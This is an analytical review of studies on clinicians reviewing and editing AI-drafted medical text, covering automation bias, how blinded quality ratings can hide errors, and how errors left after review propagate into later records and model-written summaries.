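A clinician who edits a draft may send something quite different from what they would have written alone. The best-known evidence is a small 2023 study, published as Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*. GPT-4 produced 100 scenarios about patients with cancer, each with a question from the patient, and an oncologist corrected them for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions themselves, then edited GPT-4's replies until they considered them acceptable to send. Each physician handled 26 scenarios, which gave 156 replies of each kind.

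The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Editing shortened the drafts by only 9 words on average, about 7% of the 135-word gap between the drafts and the physicians' own replies.

Length could be a matter of style, so two other physicians classified the content of the replies using ten categories, such as instructions to come in urgently, advice on self-care and education about the condition. In content, the edited replies differed from the physicians' own replies (p < 0.0001) but not detectably from the drafts (p = 0.81). Physicians also agreed with each other more on content when they started from a draft (average kappa 0.52, compared with 0.10 without one).

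Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of automation bias and anchoring, in which physicians adopt the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own. This matters because the drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination, urgently or not. In 156 ratings of the unedited drafts, the physicians saw a risk of severe harm in 11 (7.1%) and of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. The physicians considered 82.1% of the drafts safe and 58.3% fit to send without editing, according to Mass General Brigham, the health system where the study took place.

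But the similarity in content between the edited replies and the drafts doesn't show whether the dangerous advice survived editing. An oncologist could have inserted "go to the emergency department now" and left the other 160 words alone. The physicians' task was to make each draft acceptable, not to turn it into what they would have written. They may also have kept the extra education because they thought it would help patients. A 34-word reply is probably short more because the physician was busy than because they had decided the patient needed no explanation.

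The rise in agreement is open to a similar objection. Two physicians who each change a few words of the same 169-word draft will agree on most of the content, even if they would have disagreed about the patient. The study does establish that the draft largely determines which topics the reply covers.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern in emergency discharge notes. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against notes the same physicians had written earlier for the same cases. For one of the six physicians, though, the edited notes were, if anything, slightly closer to the physician's own notes (0.59) than to the drafts (0.54).

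In live use, clinicians seem to either discard a draft reply or keep most of it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that those who used more than 10% of a draft kept about 86% of it. Whether that is worrying depends on what they removed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 primary care replies, with examples of physicians keeping a draft's pleasantries but making substantive changes to the rest.

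### How far drafts are from what clinicians would write

Researchers at Dartmouth College estimated how much editing it would take to turn a model's draft into a clinician's own reply. They drew on 146,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians at one US health system. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used a model to match each sentence of a clinician's reply with content in the draft, and calculated two shares:

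precision = matching content ÷ all content in the draft

recall = matching content ÷ all content in the clinician's reply

On one set of 300 messages, to which paid clinicians had written careful replies, three small models without special adaptation averaged a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.26. At that precision, a clinician who insisted on their own reply would have to delete about 93% of the draft, and at that recall they would have to write about 74% of the reply from scratch. The drafts did better on broad themes, such as whether a reply included a medical assessment or a plan, with a combined score of 0.58 compared with 0.10 for specific content.

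The figures in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* measure the distance between two independently written replies. No clinician edited anything in the study, which leaves the time doctors spend editing to future work. Two competent clinicians can answer the same message differently, so a large distance doesn't mean the draft is wrong.

By this estimate, clinicians would apparently have to replace most of a draft to get the reply they would have written themselves, but in studies of actual editing, those who decide to use a draft keep most of it. The models and messages differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, clinicians seem to regularly accept replies quite unlike their own.

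That is harmless when both replies are good, but dangerous when the clinician's own reply would have included something the draft lacks. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The model suggested telling her that the medication might require some changes to her diet, whereas a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could read the model's advice closely and find nothing false in it. To improve it, they would have to think of the pregnancy question themselves while looking at a finished answer. Seegmiller and colleagues found that the models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information.

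### How much review improves the text

Under good conditions, review can remove most of the serious errors in a text. *For the record* reports an older study of notes produced by speech-recognition software, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, in which the share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Professional transcriptionists corrected the notes before physicians signed them.

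That makes the result a poor forecast for model-written drafts. A transcriptionist is paid to compare text with a recording, while a clinician signing a visit note usually has other work waiting. Speech-recognition errors are also easier to notice, because software that mishears a word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, which gives the reviewer a reason to go back to the recording. A language model's errors seldom produce nonsense. Even after two rounds of human checking, about one signed note in 13 contained a clinically significant error.

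A randomised pilot trial in Kyoto tested clinicians' own review of model drafts. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, had 17 physicians write discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated eye patients. Eight of them edited model drafts and nine worked from blank templates. Ophthalmologists who didn't know how each document had come about scored its overall quality from 0 to 10:

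| Document | Unedited draft | Edited draft | Written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Editing raised the scores by 1.8 and 2.7 points. The comparison is fairly direct, because the eight physicians edited the same drafts that were scored unedited. But only one ophthalmologist scored each case, and these are overall scores, not error counts.

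In the Korean study, editing helped much less. Three emergency physicians, also unaware of each note's origin, scored the notes from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Unedited draft | Edited draft | Written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Clinical utility | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |

The physicians made the drafts more concise, but the raters considered the edited notes slightly less complete and correct. The simplest explanation is that the physicians cut useful information along with the padding. The losses were tiny, though, and the raters agreed poorly on correctness. The raters also saw each unedited draft six times, once for every physician who had edited it. When Song and colleagues counted just the first viewing, only the difference in conciseness remained significant. This is weak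 evidence that editing damages good drafts, but it is a reason not to assume that a signed note is better than its draft in every respect.

Draft quality probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. The Kyoto raters thought the drafts were worse than what physicians wrote unaided, so the editors had plenty to improve. The Korean team had trained its model on 592 cases from its own hospital, and its drafts already scored higher than the physicians' notes on everything except conciseness. Time may also matter. The Kyoto physicians took about six minutes to produce a summary from a draft. The Korean physicians, whose notes were much shorter, took a median of 32 seconds, which is enough time to read and tidy a paragraph but hardly enough to compare it with the chart.

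Song and colleagues also found six omissions in the 50 Korean drafts, besides the invented splint and dressing. They checked whether the edited notes still contained the fabrication, but they compared the omissions only with notes that physicians had written without a model. In 21 of those 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item. The team concludes that the missing items were probably not important. But a physician who wouldn't think to write something down may also not notice when a draft lacks it.

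## What blinded ratings record and what they miss

The Kyoto and Korean teams had physicians score notes without telling them how each was produced. Most comparisons of model text with clinician text work this way. Blinding helps because readers judge the same words differently when the label changes. But blinded raters still have to find the errors themselves, and their scores reflect only the errors they found and thought important.

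### How an error enters a score

Researchers give a rater either one text or two texts about the same patient side by side. Some also supply the recording, transcript or chart. Without one of these, a rater can't check most facts about the patient.

The rater then fills in a form. For visit notes, this is often the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which has nine five-point items such as "accurate", "thorough", "organized" and "succinct". Researchers often adapt it for scribes. The version in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* has ten items, including "free from hallucination" and "free from bias", and a maximum score of 50.

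An error that the rater finds takes points off one or two items. An error that the rater misses takes off nothing, so the note scores as if it were correct. Suppose a scribe's note lists methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week, as a daily tablet, which can be fatal. The scores below are invented:

| Item | Polished note, rater finds the error | Polished note, rater misses the error | Plain note with no error |
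|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Free from hallucination | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Thorough | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Organized | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Comprehensible | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Succinct | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Four other items together | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Total out of 50 | 46 | 49 | 43 |

Even the rater who finds the error scores the dangerous note higher than the safe one. To reverse the order, that rater would have to deduct more than three further points from the dangerous note on other items, such as usefulness.

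Researchers then average over raters and notes, which shrinks the effect of the error again:

change in the study's mean = points lost × share of raters who noticed ÷ (items × notes)

If one of two raters notices the methotrexate error in a study of 100 notes, the mean falls by 3 × ½ ÷ (10 × 100) = 0.0015 points on a five-point scale, which is too small for any reader of the published result to see.

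Small studies show the same effect. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient clinic, 18 scribe notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and clinicians' notes for the same appointments averaged 34.6. The scribe's notes scored much higher on organisation and thoroughness but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Across 18 notes, that gap totals about three points, which could come from a trivial slip in each of three notes or a serious error in one.

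Two sets of notes with similar mean scores can differ in how often they receive low ratings. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the mean correctness scores for the model's and the physicians' notes look close, but 13 of the 150 ratings of the model's notes were only 3 out of 5, compared with 2 of the 150 for the physicians' notes.

### Similar quality scores, different numbers of errors

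Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues (2024) collected both quality scores and error counts in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. For 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, they had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary from the notes. Twenty-two physicians compared these narratives with the ones physicians had written at the time.

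Fourteen of the reviewers were hospitalists, who specialise in treating inpatients. They checked each narrative for errors against all the notes from the stay. The other eight worked in primary care or nursing facilities, where discharge summaries usually end up, and gave only general scores and a preference. Two hospitalists and two of the other physicians scored each pair.

| Measure | Model | Physicians |
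|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| All errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm of an average error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
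| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model's narratives had 60% more errors and about twice as many omissions, but the difference in overall quality ratings could have been due to chance (p = 0.21). The rating form had a scale for comprehensiveness, which reflected the omissions, but none for accuracy, so a wrong statement could lower only the overall score. Similarly, in the regression on crowdworkers' ratings, factual errors barely affected the overall score.

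The model's narratives did not contain more hallucinations. The difference of 0.08 per narrative could be due to chance, and some statements counted as hallucinations in the physicians' narratives may have been true, since a physician who had treated the patient could know things that nobody had written down.

The two harm scores give different impressions because an average per error doesn't reflect the number of errors. Errors were equally harmful on average in both kinds of text, but the model made more of them, and the hospitalists considered its narratives more harmful as a whole. Both averages are below 1, the level for distress or inconvenience.

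Serious errors also did not always show up in the scores for whole narratives. The physicians' narratives contained five omissions that scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. Yet according to the journal version, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), none of those narratives scored 4 or more overall. This may be because each narrative had two reviewers, and a reviewer who missed the omission would have lowered the average.

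Hospitalists, who had checked the notes, were less favourable to the model, rating its narratives 3.76 for quality and the physicians' 4.04 (p = 0.007). Nursing-facility physicians tended to prefer the model's narratives, rating them 3.89 and the physicians' 3.67 (p = 0.054), and primary care physicians saw little difference. One possible explanation is that readers overrate a tidy text when they haven't compared it with the source. But the groups also do different jobs. A nursing-facility physician may want a shorter summary, and a hospitalist may prefer the style that hospitalists write in.

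Reviewers preferred the physician's narrative in 195 of 400 ratings and the model's in 143, with 62 ties. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that reviewers preferred the two kinds of text equally. Recalculating the reported test (χ² = 5.2, p = 0.27) from the counts shows that it tests whether the three groups of reviewers differed from one another in their preferences. A sign test on the 338 ratings that weren't ties gives a p-value of about 0.005 in favour of the physicians. That figure overstates the certainty, because it treats four ratings of the same stay as independent, but the evidence points towards a preference for physicians' text.

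Equal totals can also result from opposite strengths. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital, with eight blinded clinicians scoring completeness, correctness and conciseness. The model's summaries were less complete but more concise than the physicians', and similarly correct. Both kinds had a median total of 14 out of 15. On a separate question about trust, both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the model's summaries (3.1%). A point gained for conciseness offsets a point lost on completeness in the total, but it may not for a clinician deciding whether to rely on the summary.

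### Raters who had the source

Quality scores can fail to reflect errors even when raters have access to the source. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) gave raters the recordings and transcripts of 97 real visits in five specialties. Suki, where most of the authors work, made the AI scribe. One physician in each specialty wrote notes from the same recordings, and two raters scored the AI and physician notes for each visit.

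Raters found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. They recorded hallucinations in a separate yes-or-no question, and the average score came from ten other items rated on a five-point scale, so a hallucination could affect the average only if it led a rater to lower an item such as accuracy. The scribe averaged 4.20 and the physicians 4.25.

The physicians' small lead came from the "succinct" item, where they scored 4.40 and the scribe 3.72, the largest difference on any item. Without it, the scribe averages 4.25 and the physicians 4.23, even though the scribe's notes contain more hallucinations.

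When asked which note they preferred, raters chose the scribe's in 47% of cases and the physician's in 39%, even though the physician's notes had the higher average score. That lead, 89 choices to 74, could easily be chance. Preferences also varied by specialty. The two obstetrics and gynaecology raters preferred the physician's notes in 88% and 65% of cases, while the two cardiology raters preferred the scribe's in 70% and 50%. Because each specialty had only one physician author, nobody can tell whether the scribe was worse at obstetrics or the obstetrician was an unusually good writer.

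Palm and colleagues report high agreement between raters about hallucinations, but agreement doesn't show that raters found most of them. Suppose that 10% of notes contain a hallucination, each of two raters independently catches half of these, and neither raises a false alarm. They agree on every sound note and on half of the flawed ones, because in a quarter of those both catch the error and in another quarter both miss it:

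agreement = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 95%

Each rater misses half the errors, yet the two agree on 95% of notes.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) also gave raters the source records. Seven British primary care doctors invented 70 patient records, each covering ten contacts with a practice. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors from the group rated both summaries.

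The doctors' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00, though GPT-4's had the higher average in 25 of the 70 cases. Padding probably lowered GPT-4's scores more than mistakes did. Raters agreed that the doctors' summaries had no superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4's. Despite the lower overall scores, raters were more willing to accept GPT-4's summaries for clinical use without edits.

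Raters pointed out 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They labelled only one of these a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that the doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because control was worsening. According to the record, the doctor increased it because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet.

These counts are probably too low, because the researchers took them from the raters' comments and didn't compare every statement with the record. The doctors who wrote summaries needed a median of seven minutes just to read and absorb a record. At that pace, a rater would have spent about three and a half hours reading their 30 assigned records. The blinding was also weak, since raters correctly identified the author 89.8% of the time.

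Very low counts of flagged errors are equally hard to interpret. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians to rate three models' answers to 30 questions from a public medical forum. In 150 ratings per model, the physicians flagged a hallucination once for one model and never for the other two. They rated some models as more accurate than others, so they weren't approving everything. But nobody had listed the errors beforehand, so the low count could mean that hallucinations were rare or that the physicians missed them.

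### Where the preference wins came from

A preference win is a result in which reviewers score model text higher than clinician text or choose it over clinician text. The best-known example comes from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, which used questions posted on Reddit, a public online forum. According to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, health professionals compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 questions, preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, and rated them higher for quality and empathy.

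A forum post comes without the patient's chart, so a rater can't tell whether an answer overlooks kidney disease or a current medication. The physicians were also answering strangers' questions in public, and may not have written as carefully as they could. The ratings are therefore good evidence of how the answers read, but much weaker evidence of how safe a drafted reply to a clinic's own patient would be.

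Harder questions can reverse the result. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* tested ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment that health professionals, mostly physicians, had sent to an advice service. Evaluators rated the information in ChatGPT's answers markedly lower in quality than the information in physicians' answers, and they found factual errors in it three to eight times as often. The evaluators noticed some errors in fluent text, but the study can't show how many they missed.

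*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers 23 studies of replies to patients' messages, which differ in who rated the replies and on what scales. In four of them, by Small, Robinson, Soroudi, Hao and their respective colleagues, the model's replies scored higher than clinicians' for empathy or communication style but about the same for accuracy or information. If a study averages one accuracy item with several items about communication, such a model will score higher overall without being more accurate.

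Two other studies in the review don't fit this pattern. In one, four primary care physicians rated GPT-4's replies above clinicians' on everything, including accuracy, but they judged only ten messages. In the other, a dermatology study of 31 messages, raters usually preferred the physicians' replies and scored them higher for accuracy, readability and empathy. The studies used different generations of models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

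The choice of scale matters even when a study does not compare the model with clinicians. Five urologists rated ChatGPT's answers to 100 patient messages as generally accurate, with minimal harm, but considered only 47% of them acceptable. If the study had reported only accuracy and harm, the answers would have seemed nearly ready to send.

Ratings also depend on things that have little to do with errors. Lay readers' satisfaction doesn't always match clinicians' ratings of the information, and in one study from the review, satisfaction varied with the length of clinicians' replies. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found that people also give higher empathy scores to replies they believe a physician wrote.

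### Preferred X-ray reports that still had errors

Reviewers comparing two reports can prefer one with a serious error if the other is worse. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology*, therefore measured preferences and errors separately. They built Flamingo-CXR, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, and recruited 16 radiologists in India. In one task, a radiologist chose the more useful of two reports without knowing which was the model's. In the other, a radiologist corrected a single report, explained each correction and stated whether the error was clinically significant.

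In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) report that the model's report was rated equivalent to the radiologist's or preferred to it in 233 of 300 cases (77.7%) in one dataset and 170 of 303 (56.1%) in the other. These figures count ties in the model's favour, including any tie between two reports that are both wrong.

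*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that both the model's and the radiologists' reports had clinically significant errors. The model's errors were most often about the finding itself or its location, while the radiologists' were more often about the finding or its severity. A percentage of cases won doesn't show this difference, but the difference matters to whoever checks the drafts, because a reviewer used to correcting colleagues' judgements of severity may not think to check which lung a report describes.

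How researchers combine raters also changes the headline. In the 2023 version of the study, at least one of two radiologists preferred the model's report in over 60% of cases. If each radiologist independently prefers it with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)²

With p = 0.5, this gives 75%. It reaches 60% when p is about 0.37, so a result of "over 60%" is possible even if the average radiologist chooses the model's report in well under half of cases. Radiologists looking at the same pair won't be fully independent, but the rule still produces a higher number than averaging their individual choices would.

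Acceptance and error rates can also agree. In another chest X-ray study that Huang and colleagues review, radiologists' reports did slightly better than AI reports on both measures, with an acceptance rate of 73.3% versus 70.5% and a rate of missed findings of 17.8% versus 18.5%. Huang and colleagues judged none of their 101 included studies to be at low risk of bias, so neither agreement nor divergence between the two measures has strong support yet.

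### Eleven scribes that scored below clinicians

The clearest case of model-written notes scoring below clinicians' notes comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs health care for US military veterans. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the study, in which Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits and gave the recordings to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty blinded raters then scored the notes on a ten-item version of the PDQI-9.

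The visits covered acute back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a nurse's follow-up of heart failure. Some recordings were deliberately difficult. According to Federal Practitioner, two had accented speech, one had background noise and one had speech through a mask. For each visit, 11 scribes and three clinicians wrote notes.

The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives the scores for three of them:

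| Visit | Clinicians (out of 50) | Scribes (out of 50) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure follow-up | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

The scribes also scored lower on every one of the ten items. HealthDay (2026) reports the three largest deficits, which were for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. On those same items, the scribes in the outpatient trial and in the study by Palm and colleagues had done at least as well as the clinicians:

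| Scribe's score minus clinician's, in points | Veterans study | Palm and colleagues | Outpatient trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | −1.23 | +0.43 | +0.61 |
| Organized | −1.06 | +0.18 | +0.78 |
| Useful | −1.03 | +0.02 | +0.28 |

All three studies used versions of the same instrument, so the scale doesn't automatically favour model text. The Veterans total included freedom from hallucination, which Palm and colleagues left out of theirs, but that one item can't explain deficits of more than a point on the other items.

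The clinicians in the Veterans study did not do better than the scribes because they remembered the visits, since they worked from the same recordings. The physicians in the study by Palm and colleagues also worked from recordings. But the Veterans clinicians were writing for a study, away from the pressures of a clinic. The outpatient trial compared its scribe's notes with notes from current practice, which are easier to beat.

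The tools and the recordings probably explain more. Palm and colleagues tested one company's product and excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, whereas the Veterans study averaged scores across 11 products and deliberately included noise. An average of 2 points per item on the noisy visit suggests that some scribes may have failed almost completely. Noise can't explain the whole result, because the scribes also scored lower than the clinicians on the other four visits, though masks or accents may have made some of those harder too. Contractual limits prevented the researchers from interpreting results for individual vendors, so the average can't show whether the best scribe matched the clinicians.

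Raters in the Veterans study may also have had an advantage in spotting omissions. NEJM Clinician reports that six raters scored each note. Five visits with six raters each would account for all 30 raters, so each rater may have read all 14 notes about a single visit. If so, a rater who saw a symptom in several notes would notice when another note left it out, whereas a clinician reviewing one draft has no other notes to compare it with.

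The Veterans result shows that raters don't always favour model text. It is weaker evidence that they notice errors in well-written notes, because they marked the scribes down for organisation and comprehensibility as well as accuracy. Some of those low marks could come from a bad impression on one item lowering the scores on others, as happened with the crowdworkers who rated irrelevant answers. To show that raters catch errors in fluent text, a study would need notes that they score well for organisation and clarity but poorly for accuracy because they found the errors.

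## Why preferred text can still leave more errors after review

Studies that compare two kinds of text usually stop once the raters have scored them. In a clinic, a reviewer then corrects the text, and only what is still wrong afterwards can affect the patient. If each text contains at most one error, then for every 1,000 texts

residual errors = 1,000 × share of texts with an error × miss rate

The figures in this example are invented:

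| Per 1,000 texts | Plain text | Polished text |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with an error | 100 | 60 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 75% |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 60 | 15 |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 45 |

The polished texts start with fewer errors but have more left after review. They would probably also win a blinded comparison, because the high miss rate that leaves errors in them also raises their scores. If raters miss errors at the same rates as these reviewers, they will notice 60 in the plain texts and 15 in the polished ones, so the polished texts will seem to have a quarter as many errors when they really have 60% as many.

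### When the polished text is safer

Polished text leaves fewer errors than plain text if

miss rate (polished) ÷ miss rate (plain) < error share (plain) ÷ error share (polished)

In the example, the right-hand side is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67, so the polished text is safer if reviewers miss less than 1.67 × 40% = 67% of its errors. If they missed 60%, 36 errors would remain, four fewer than in the plain text.

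A lower error rate in the polished texts can also reverse the result. If 3% of them had an error and reviewers still missed 75% of those errors, about 23 would remain. At any error rate below 4%, which a good enough model could reach, the polished texts would leave fewer errors than the plain ones even if nobody reviewed them.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Expected harm is the number of residual errors of each kind multiplied by the harm that one such error causes, added up over all kinds. Suppose that a dangerous error does as much harm as 20 minor ones, and that the 40 and 45 residual errors divide like this (again invented):

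| Per 1,000 texts | Plain text | Polished text |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors left | 36 | 42 |
| Dangerous errors left | 4 | 3 |
| Harm, in units of one minor error | 116 | 102 |

Here the polished text leaves more errors but does less harm.

### Which of these numbers exist

Nobody seems to have measured both how often plain and polished versions of the same clinical content contain errors and how often reviewers miss those errors. Some researchers have estimated how many drafts contain an error, and others have measured how many planted errors physicians miss, but they used different texts and different reviewers. Estimates that combine these results vary widely. With the strictest review standard in the three-scribe audit (27.8% of notes flawed) and a miss rate of 18%, about 50 notes in 1,000 would still have an error after review. With the most lenient standard (96.5%) and a miss rate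 of 75%, about 724 would.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, come closest to measuring both quantities together. In 2024, clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya could press a button to have GPT-4o comment on their notes and suggest diagnoses and treatment. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these encounters. They judged the advice harmful in 115 (7.8%) and found it reflected in the final record in 67 of those (58%):

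1,000 × 7.8% × 58% ≈ 46 per 1,000 encounters

The same panel considered 99% of the responses well communicated, so good marks for communication said little about whether the advice was safe.

The 58% isn't quite a miss rate. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases with major safety concerns, many turned out to be judgement calls. In most, the model had failed to object to something the clinician had already written, such as a wrong test or treatment, so the clinician could "adopt" the advice by leaving the note alone. Agweyu and colleagues contrast the 58% with the 22% of cases in which clinicians acted on beneficial advice, and infer that harmful advice was much more likely to be followed. But acting on beneficial advice meant changing the note, so part of the gap may reflect how often clinicians changed anything.

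The clinicians' first notes raised safety concerns in 37% of encounters. After the model's advice, that risk was partly or fully removed in 118 encounters, or about 80 per 1,000. This is more than the 46 in which harmful advice reached the record, and follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. But the count gives every risk equal weight, and there was no comparison group without the model.

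### What happens to an error after the signature

An error that remains after review becomes part of the record that later writers rely on. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues audited, the patient's maternal grandmother had had cancer, but the scribe's note attributed it to the patient's mother. A colleague who estimates the patient's inherited risk a year later has only the note to go on.

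If a model then summarises the chart, "mother had cancer" is faithful to it, and a reviewer who checks the summary against the chart will find support for the claim. Checking against the source record catches a fabrication in the first draft but makes it look correct in later ones. Suppose that ten later documents draw on the note, a quarter of them repeat the error, and reviewers miss it nine times in ten. Each residual error would then lead to 10 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 2.3 further wrong documents (these figures are invented too). An obviously garbled entry is less likely to spread this far, because the next reader may question it.

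Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested the step from record to summary on 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical care records. They made two versions of each record. In one, a model reworded a passage from a note. In the other, it also added a diagnosis that the record didn't mention, describing it as possible or not excluded. A second model then wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary from each version.

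The added diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record in 24.6% of pairs when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across six summarising models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Scores for the summaries' overall quality barely changed, much as a single error has little effect on an average of human ratings.

These models nearly always kept the diagnosis as "possible", and at most 0.6% of summaries stated it as confirmed. Their instructions were to write only from the notes and keep any hedging, so they were largely doing as asked with a record that was already wrong. That may be why the two models with the highest accuracy ratings also repeated the most added diagnoses.

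A possible diagnosis can still lead to tests and treatment. A clinician on the team examined 24 pairs and judged that 14 of the additions were unsupported diagnoses. Seven of those carried over into the summary, and in five the clinician expected unnecessary tests or a change in care. These rates may not apply to current hospital records, because the notes predate language models and most of the additions copied the stiff wording of diagnosis codes.

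The experiment also showed that model-written notes affected later summaries through their content, with almost no effect from their style. Liu and colleagues inserted model-written summaries of earlier notes into the records, and the later discharge summaries got slightly worse. When the insertions made up half the record, rated accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied human text. But when a model reworded the copied text without changing its content, similarity to the clinicians' summaries changed by at most 0.07 percentage points.

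In a February 2026 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues studied how language models handle plainly false medical statements. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how they added a single invented recommendation to real discharge summaries. One told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it as ordinary guidance. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that mistakes in realistic discharge notes fooled the models more often than those in social media conversations. Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but the University of Nebraska Medical Center says it covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

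Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that models can "treat confident medical language as true by default". That is plausible, but the social media material and the discharge notes differed in their claims as well as their language. The social media material consisted of common health myths, which were probably debunked many times in the models' training data, whereas the researchers made up the recommendations in the discharge notes.

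### Clinicians' own notes are not a clean baseline

Clinicians' own notes also contain errors, which weakens the case against using model drafts because of the errors that remain after review. Fox and colleagues had hoped to use clinician-written notes as an answer key for testing automated checkers, and audited them first. The notes came from two public collections, PriMock57 (UK clinicians with actors as patients) and ACI-Bench (simulated US visits).

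Models did the auditing. For each consultation, a model listed the facts in the transcript, and three further model calls criticised the list. A model then compared the clinician's note with the transcript and the list. It counted a discrepancy as material if it could change the patient's understanding or care. All 98 notes had at least one:

| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
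|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Error | 139 | 57 |
| Statement the transcript doesn't support | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertainty turned into fact | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

This standard was strict, and 17 of the 98 notes failed the final check even after a model had repaired them, making an average of 16 to 19 edits to each. If every note fails a test, the result can't be used to separate good notes from bad ones. The PriMock57 notes are also terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. But terseness can't explain the other three kinds of error, which average 4.8 per note in PriMock57 and 3.0 in ACI-Bench. Some of the unsupported statements may be true.

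The average of 1.1 verified errors per note in the same team's audit of scribes doesn't show that scribes are far more accurate than clinicians, because that audit had a much higher threshold for counting something as an error. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample of the possible errors under the lenient standard, the scribes' notes averaged 8.9 errors each, which is between the two averages for clinicians. Even that comparison is rough, because the scribe audit sometimes counted one error several times.

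Clinicians' notes have another disadvantage in the calculation, which is that usually nobody reviews them. Any error that the author doesn't notice while writing stays in. A reviewed draft therefore leaves fewer errors than a clinician's own note if

error rate of drafts × miss rate < error rate of clinicians' notes

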